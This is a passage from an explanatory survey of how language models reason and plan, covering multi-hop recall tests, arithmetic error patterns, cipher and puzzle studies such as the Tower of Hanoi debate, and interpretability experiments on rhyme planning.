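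Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital were largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude named things that weren't capitals. In the most important test, they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not predict this answer. However, they also found such a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route on the same prompt.

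The second hop looks a lot like two heuristics added together. One favours Texan answers, the other favours capitals, and both support Austin. Simple rules can therefore carry out a real two-step inference if one rule's output is another's input, which a bag of independent rules doesn't allow.

### Chains of unrelated facts

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results on questions designed to make shortcuts unlikely, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The first hop always produces a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's number of seats in Congress. The second hop uses that number to look up an item in an ordered list, which may be the elements, the US states in order of joining the union, or the Nobel laureates by year (1900 plus the number). A third hop might be finding the state's motto or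 the day of the month on which the laureate was born.

Hardly any text would connect Tesla's age at death with an element, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the pair. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one succeeds less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "17th US president" because they are so common that a model can treat them as another name for the person.

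The models had to begin their response with the answer. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

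With four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated the scores.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5, which did somewhat worse than Opus 4 on this test, got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. It could also chain lookups without writing anything when the prompt contained the facts. When Greenblatt put a table of possible answers for each hop in the prompt and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

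The difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving a second fact from the weights once the first is available. The small networks that Wang and colleagues trained had the same problem, because their upper layers could use a fact only if training had stored a second copy of it there.

Those networks were better at comparing two ages, which they could look up at the same time, and Greenblatt found a similar contrast. When asked to add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number equaled the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. On sums of six facts, Gemini's total was within 10 of the correct one about three quarters of the time, with typical answers close to 300. Gemini may have been estimating the total, but an error of a few years in one person's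 age would have the same effect.

### What filler and repetition can add

Greenblatt had already found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51%. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024, so newer models seem to have learned to use filler.

It is surprising that counting to 300 helps, because filler tokens can't lengthen the longest possible chain of dependent steps. In a standard transformer, information at one position can reach a later position only at the same layer or a higher one. Each extra token does add a position at which all the layers run, so the model can do more work in parallel. Filler may help by letting the model attempt the same retrieval at many positions, which would make it more likely that the first fact is ready early enough for the second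 lookup.

Repeating the question five times worked about as well as filler. Repetition has an additional advantage because the model can't attend to later text. In the first copy, it processes "What element has atomic number" before reaching the words that identify whose age it needs. From the second copy on, every position can attend to the whole question.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better on this kind of test in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* compared it with GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks, and Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens. On chained lookups, GPT-5.5 got 63% right and Astra 100%, even with ten hops. On competition maths, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra 77%. Astra improved less on puzzles, solving 31% of the Sudoku problems and 15% of those based on KenKen, a number puzzle, compared with 25% and 3% for GPT-5.5. These puzzles usually require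 trying possibilities and rejecting those that fail, which is hard to do in a fixed number of layers.

More hops still cause trouble when the facts come from memory. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote new questions and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, running each question 20 or 50 times. One series starts from an airport named after an inventor, counts the letters in the inventor's surname, and asks for the element with that atomic number. Each version identifies the city that the airport serves less directly than the one before:

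| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

In the last row, accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when the question added a hop through Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact. If each hop had its own chance of failing, adding an easy one should have lowered accuracy very little, so the drop suggests that the model was running out of layers in which to finish the chain. But these are a few questions from a set of 24, and Subramani picked them as instructive examples.

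Astra's design may explain part of the jump. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited their use of this technique, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suggests that even a little looping could help a lot, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. A looped model would not need the second copy of each fact that Wang and colleagues' networks lacked. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence, and no outside researcher has been able to check either explanation.

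In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Baert (2026) tested models on long calculations that require no factual knowledge. Each problem gives four variables starting values, changes them in a series of steps such as b = b − d, and asks for one final value. Measured by the number of steps at which a model is right half the time, Astra handled problems about four times as long as Sol did and seven times as long as GPT-4 did.

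Baert then noticed that Astra could predict the results of some long chains without doing all the steps. Operations like division make some results much more likely than others, so a model can often make a good guess even when the problems are random. Baert wrote new versions in which any result is possible, one made up of swaps and another of addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. Every model's score fell, and Astra's lead shrank to about threefold.

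Even the harder versions don't directly measure how many steps a model takes in sequence. A network can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, as in the game with five cups, and so handle a long chain in a few rounds. A model that answers a 20-step problem correctly may have needed only five sequential layers.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Long additions are useful tests because each wrong digit gives a clue to what went wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% in every model that didn't run code. Even at 20 digits, most of the models made a noticeable number of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, usually by writing a short Python script, but it sometimes didn't use the tool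 or copied the result wrongly.

This test of latent reasoning was less strict than Greenblatt's. The paper doesn't specify how much hidden reasoning the models could do, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason before they answer, so some of their errors may come from that reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B don't reason in this way, so their results are cleaner evidence.

A model also produces its answer over many forward passes. The digits it has already written help it track its position in the answer, but it can't work out the next carry from them, as in Qwen3-4B's ten-digit sums.

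Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake account for most wrong answers. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, shifting 47 by one place turns 47 + 38 into 470 + 38 = 508. They counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would almost never happen by chance.

The other kind is an error on a borderline carry. In 452 + 345, the tens digits add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer starts with 7. In 452 + 355, they add up to 10, so a 1 carries and the answer starts with 8. A model makes this error if it carries in the first case or fails to carry in the second.

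| Model | Digits per token | Wrong answers explained by the two kinds of mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to three | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to three | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | One | 55.6% |

Most of Claude's mistakes involved borderline carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. How far a model shifted a number depended on the length of its tokens. Claude and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a full token, while the Gemini models and Gemma usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which left no shorter token at the end.

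Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both solved all 500 of its arithmetic problems without written steps. Those problems differed from the ones given to the older models, so the result doesn't show how either newer model would do on a problem with two 100-digit numbers. The older models' mistakes are still useful evidence of how those models did arithmetic.

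A misaligned answer suggests that the model added correctly but used the wrong digits. Memorised sums probably don't explain this error, because the answer is correct for a different problem from the one the model was given. The model seems to have a method for adding columns that works on whatever digits it receives. That method could still be a set of small rules, such as one for adding 7 and 8, as long as the model applies the same set at every position.

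Borderline carries are better evidence of how the models handle a single column. Someone who used the school method and occasionally forgot to carry would forget after a total of 18 about as often as after a total of 10. The models' errors were concentrated at 9 and 10, as we would expect if they estimate the carry as a continuous quantity, which Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B. An exact method with a lookahead of only a few columns could also explain some of these errors, because a total of 9 or 10 may depend on a carry from further right, and Bie and colleagues' count includes both cases.

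Bie and colleagues also asked whether one error at a borderline carry makes another more likely. If the errors are independent, they should compound as Dziri and colleagues described for long chains of steps. About a fifth of columns produce a borderline carry, so adding two 75-digit numbers involves around 15. With a 2% chance of failing at each one, a model would avoid carry errors on 74% of such sums. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and recorded how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The results were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last borderline carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the final digits.

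A roughly constant failure rate suggests that the model uses the same mechanism along the whole number. If it used a bag of heuristics with separate rules for separate positions, it would probably fail more often at some positions than at others. The errors therefore look like those of a noisy algorithm across columns, but the model may still use several approximate rules to compute the carry within a column. This describes only some of Gemma's errors, since 44% of its wrong answers fit neither kind of mistake.

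## Tests of models that write out their reasoning

A model that writes out its steps can in principle follow any algorithm. But its steps could also imitate solutions in its training text, and they would then be right when a problem resembles those solutions and unreliable otherwise.

### Decoding shifted letters

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding moves each letter back three places. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, chose this task because it separates difficulty from familiarity. A shift of 13 requires the most counting, because larger shifts can be decoded in fewer steps by counting forwards and wrapping around from Z to A. But it is by far the most common shift online, where forums use it to hide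 spoilers.

"Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought" (Prabhakar et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The test used seven-letter strings, ranging from ordinary words like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw", at all 25 possible shifts. When GPT-4 had to answer at once, it got nothing right at most shifts. When it decoded one letter per line, its average accuracy was 32%.

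Each possible way of decoding predicts a different pattern:

| Method | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Exact rule | 100% at every shift |
| Counting, with occasional slips | Falls as the number of places to count rises |
| Memorised ciphers | High only at common shifts, above all 13 |
| Favouring probable answers | Higher for ordinary words than for nonsense |

GPT-4's results combined the last three. Accuracy fell from a shift of 1 to a shift of 12 and recovered at the largest shifts, where going forwards is shorter. Suppose each place counted goes wrong 1% of the time (an invented figure). For a shift of $n$, a seven-letter word then comes out right with probability

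$$0.99^{\,7\min(n,\,26-n)}$$

The predicted accuracy is 93% for shifts of 1 and 25, 43% for 12 and 40% for 13. GPT-4's accuracy instead jumped at 13, which is a sign of memorisation. GPT-4 also sometimes confused the two directions. At a shift of 20, for example, it sometimes moved a letter 6 places back instead of forwards.

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the probability of the answer. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the most ordinary words and 26% of the least probable strings. It made a mistake in the written letters for 84 of the 100 ordinary words, but still gave the right final answer for 55 of those 84. If the letters it writes are S, T, A, Z, the model may still answer "stay". This tendency to answer with a likely word causes errors when the correct answer is nonsense. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote all the letters of 21 nonsense strings correctly, then gave the wrong final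 answer for 14 of them.

Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning is a noisy version of genuine reasoning, influenced by memorisation and probability. There is strong evidence that GPT-4 used neither an exact rule nor memory alone, but weaker evidence that it counted through the alphabet. Each letter of the decoded text comes from a single forward pass, and nearby letters probably appear together in training text more often than distant ones. A collection of memorised letter pairs would therefore also become less accurate as the distance between letters grows.

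GPT-4 needed to write the letters out. When the prompt told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about the level of answering immediately, though newer models do gain something from filler. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. It could evidently do the arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters, which one would not expect from a model using a single general procedure.

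### School problems with new numbers

Another way to look for pattern matching is to change a problem without changing the steps it requires. GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems, some of which may be in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They gave the models eight worked examples before each question, so the models wrote out their steps.

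For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The largest drops, up to 65%, came from adding a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In an invented example, a baker sells 12 loaves for £3 each, and two of them are slightly burnt. The baker still takes £36, but a model might subtract the two burnt loaves.

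Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. But their results varied between models. GPT-4o, for example, did about as well on the new versions of the questions as on the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment with a statistical test for each model, and also tested whether models are sensitive to larger numbers within the questions' range. A drop in performance caused by larger numbers would be evidence of a weakness in arithmetic more than in logic, although a general method of arithmetic should not be so sensitive to slightly larger numbers either.

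A 2026 LessWrong post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, repeated the irrelevant-clause test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used new clauses generated by a language model, because Apple had not released the originals. Many of the new clauses turned out to be relevant. For instance, a reader could reasonably think that burnt loaves sell for less. One auditor kept 12% of the questions as having truly irrelevant clauses, and another kept 36%. On either selection, none of the three models did significantly worse with the clauses than without them.

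With so few questions left, the test could have missed a small effect. But it is evidence against drops anywhere near 65%, even for GPT-4o, the best performer in the original study. Because the test used new clauses, it can't show how many of Apple's clauses had the same flaw.

### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made a broader claim about reasoning models, using puzzles that become harder with more pieces while the rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255.

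The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, on puzzles of increasing size. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less as they approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their token limits.

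The models' written reasoning followed the same pattern. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles it tried wrong solutions first, and on the hardest it often settled on an early mistake.

Two findings bear on whether the models were following an algorithm. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt barely changed the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, in either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The number of correct moves also varied unexpectedly with the puzzle and its size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen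 few examples.

### Which objections held up

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but 13 disks would take about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the tests with more than 12 disks.

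This doesn't explain the collapse, because the list for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that models fail well before the limit and suggests that they stop early by choice, citing outputs where a model declines to list every move. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 disks the first illegal or wrong move typically comes around move 40, so most of these answers go wrong long before length could be a problem.

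Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) re-tested the Tower of Hanoi in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their results support the earlier findings. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, but it still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from 4 disks and often moved pieces back and forth without making progress.

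The objection to River Crossing was correct. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the original study had counted the models' attempts at those versions as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them but pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

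That result is less impressive than it sounds because, with four seats, one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, using the same two moves over and over. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where very few sequences work. So the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued. A model can continue a simple pattern for many moves and still fail at a short problem that requires search.

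Lawsen's last objection was that models can solve the Tower of Hanoi if they are allowed to answer with a program. Several models did this for 15 disks with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm figures. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. Both points seem right, since a model can reproduce an algorithm as text and still be unable to carry it out reliably, step by step, in its own reasoning.

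Re-testing therefore confirmed the collapse at 8 disks for models of early 2025, but there is evidence against the broader claim of a fundamental barrier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided the Tower of Hanoi among many separate model calls and completed the more than one million moves required for 20 disks without a mistake. Newer models also improved quickly on other logic puzzles. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles, o3 solved 3% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from November 2025.

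### Long calculations with and without code

Frontier models still fail at long exact calculations when they have to do them in writing. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a task with no obvious shortcut. A hidden formula consists of many terms. Each term can be switched on or off, and is true when three particular bits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of the switched-on terms are true.

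The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and has to find the next term among 220 possibilities. It must first cancel out the effect of the known terms on each row. It can't guess the next term from the data alone or from the earlier terms alone.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Opus, running code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
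| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Both models reasoned at high effort before answering. The method is the same at every size, so a model that solves the task with 15 terms could also solve it with 255 if it carried out the steps reliably enough. About half the known terms are switched on in any row, so 255 terms and 32 rows require roughly 4,000 small checks. At one error per thousand checks, the chance of getting them all right is about 2%. Dziri and colleagues described this compounding of errors in 2023. Newer models can handle longer tasks before it becomes a problem, but it still occurs.

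Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing the program was enough. Two smaller Qwen models first solved one step with code, then had to solve the next while they could see the successful program but not run it. Their accuracy was below 1%, and three chances to revise didn't help, so the benefit came from having a computer execute the steps exactly.

### When written steps hurt

A model trained to write out its steps can also do worse than one trained to answer directly. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models to judge whether statements in formal logic are true. One model in each pair learned to write a proof before its verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Training used statements with proofs up to the median length, and the tests used statements with longer proofs.

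Written proofs helped with broad, shallow sets, which contain many different statements that each need relatively few steps, but hurt with narrow, deep sets. The deepest set was based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. On that set, models with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better when they answered directly.

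The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but many of their failures on deep problems came from proofs that never ended and so gave no verdict. Correct verdicts also weren't always backed by valid proofs, so the final scores don't measure how well the models reasoned.

To test whether the pattern was specific to logic, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to judge whether one item leads to another in chains such as "A leads to B, and B leads to C". As the number of separate chains grew, the direct model became less accurate on distances not seen in training, while the model that listed the items stayed accurate. But when the chains doubled in length, the listing model had to be four times as wide to keep its training accuracy, while the direct model had to be only twice as wide. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of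 the researchers, suggests that a long trace dilutes the information needed for the answer.

Models that answer directly may do well on narrow tasks because a few heuristics cover most of the cases, although the study doesn't identify those heuristics. Its findings also may not apply to the reasoning models that people use. The study's models learned from fixed, correct proofs, whereas developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which can teach a model when to stop or try something else.

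### Noticing a wrong step

If a model only continues text in a familiar style, a mistake in its working should carry through to the answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested this by giving 13 models the first part of a solution to a GSM8K problem, sometimes with a planted error, and asking them to finish it. In one case the planted error was 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27, although it had answered 28 when the working was correct. In another case, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong figure a typo, recalculated it and got the right answer.

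| Model | Correct start | Start with an arithmetic error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Other changes reduced accuracy less on average. Accuracy fell by about 9 points when the written reasoning switched units, for example from minutes to seconds, and by about 3 points when it attributed a false equation to the author of the problem. Adding irrelevant remarks to the solution made almost no difference. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be chance.

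The stronger models don't just continue whatever working they receive. But they could solve these school problems from the beginning, so they may succeed by redoing the calculation. A harder case is a mistake the model made itself, on a problem it can't easily redo.

Self-correction was much rarer in *AhaPro* (2026), which compared the first and last answers in the reasoning of 11 models on picture-and-word puzzles. Every model's last answers scored higher than its first, but the models corrected only 3% to 23% of their initial errors. GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most, from 4.5% to 15.9%, and never changed a correct first answer.

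*TuringSpace* (2026) examined open-weight models on interactive visual tests designed to distinguish people from bots. When a model formed a wrong belief early, it questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. Models also tended to invent evidence for the belief, especially when they reasoned for longer. Phrases of doubt in a chain of thought are therefore weak evidence of checking. However, these tests depend heavily on reading a screenshot, and a model that misperceives an image may have nothing reliable to check its belief against. In mathematics and programming, a model can often test an idea by calculating or running a program.

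### New proofs and unfamiliar games

Within weeks of the first version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a change that Quanta Magazine says caused intellectual whiplash. The models later went far beyond competition problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

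The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports separate computer checks, which also confirmed a 76,000-line version.

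Models also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, in results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

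These results rule out the view that such models only repeat stored solutions, because there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to memorise. One could still argue that models recombine familiar steps, but that is a much weaker claim, since human mathematicians also build new proofs largely out of known techniques.

The results are less informative about the network alone. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, so the software around a model can also matter a great deal.

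The length of the Lean proof also makes it very unlikely that Claude wrote it without corrections. If one line in a million were wrong, a 17-million-line proof would be free of errors about once in 24 million attempts. Claude, Alpöge or the proof checker must have caught mistakes along the way. A process with reliable checking can tolerate many bad steps, as long as good ones come up often enough.

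Heuristics could still operate within each forward pass. A bag of learned rules might suggest a plausible next step, while the written text records what the model has tried and lets it return to an earlier point. The search would then take place in the text, as it does in the Sudoku model that writes out its failed branches. Or a forward pass might compare several continuations before the model writes one of them. Either process could produce a correct proof, so distinguishing them requires examining the network's internal computations while it writes.

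## Looking for planning inside language models

Researchers have looked for planning in short pieces of output, namely rhyming couplets, the choice between "a" and "an", and a few lines of code, because a proof of a major theorem is far too long to trace through a network layer by layer. They use "planning" to mean several different things, which explains some of the disagreement about whether language models do it.

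Suppose a model has read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and is about to write a second line that will end in "rabbit". This table separates four claims about its internal state at that moment:

| Claim | What it means here | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By-product | Features that help predict the next word also happen to help with later ones | A probe can read later words, but a model trained with no reason to prepare for them does about as well |
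| Future word | A feature for "rabbit" is already active, and makes the model end the line with it | Changing the feature changes the last word |
| Writing towards a word | The same feature affects the words in between | Changing it changes those words so that they lead to the new ending |
| Comparison by outcome | The model represents several possible lines, evaluates how each would turn out, and picks one | Changing only the evaluation of one line changes which line it writes |

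A model is searching only if it compares options by their outcomes. Leela's look-ahead in chess is closer to writing towards a chosen word, because a later move affects the present one. The taxi model's compass steers it towards a destination, but there is no sign that the model compares routes.

Probes provide little evidence about whether a model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

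### Preparation or by-product

Ordinary training creates an incentive to prepare for later tokens. Each forward pass leaves vectors that later positions can read, and training adjusts the weights to reduce errors at those positions too. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways useful information could end up in those vectors. In pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help with later tokens, even though they don't help with the present one. With breadcrumbs, the features that are best for the present token are also the ones that later tokens need.

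They separated the two by changing the training. If $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, ordinary training follows the gradient

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j>i$ reward a forward pass for helping later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, leaving only $j=i$, and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier vectors, but its training doesn't reward preparing them for later use. The drop in performance compared with an ordinary model measures pre-caching.

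They first built a task that makes preparation necessary. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x$ and a switch. The correct output is $x$ when the switch is off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers when it is on. The current answer never includes $\sin(10x)$ for the current number, but a network that computes this value immediately can add up ten stored values later.

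The ordinary network learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which meant about 90% of the sines were never needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, both ways. The loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Most of what GPT-2 uses from earlier positions therefore seems to be breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which were tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

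*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In Gemma 2, the features shaped most by pre-caching contributed less to predicting the next few tokens than features that directly served the current prediction.

These are averages over all kinds of text, and most words don't need preparation, so a model could plan when a task requires it and still show almost no pre-caching. Wu and colleagues also trained ordinary and myopic models with the GPT-2 design to multiply. On products of two five-digit numbers, padded with zeros to ten digits, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic one 5%. Similarly, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models trained on an artificial grammar mostly held information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held information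 about tokens further ahead.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Rhyme is a good test of planning because the first line of a couplet determines what the second must rhyme with before the model starts writing it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

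Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before Claude had written any of the second line of a poem. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude tended to end the line with "habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

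The features also influenced the words in between. When Claude wrote "like", the "rabbit" features supported features for making a comparison, which suit an ending such as "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and had Claude rewrite the whole line, it changed the line's structure to suit the new ending. They also added "rabbit" or "green" features to 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, adding "green" changed the next line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

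The experiment shows that, at least in some poems, Claude represents a future word and writes towards it. It doesn't show that Claude compared the two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", by working out how a line ending in each would read, even though both were active at once. Rules for sound and meaning could each have added support to both words, and the stronger candidate could then have shaped the line.

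The sample was also selective. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. They studied one model, whose weights are not public. Its developer had trained it well beyond predicting text, so the result can't show that next-token prediction alone leads to planning.

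### Couplets in open models

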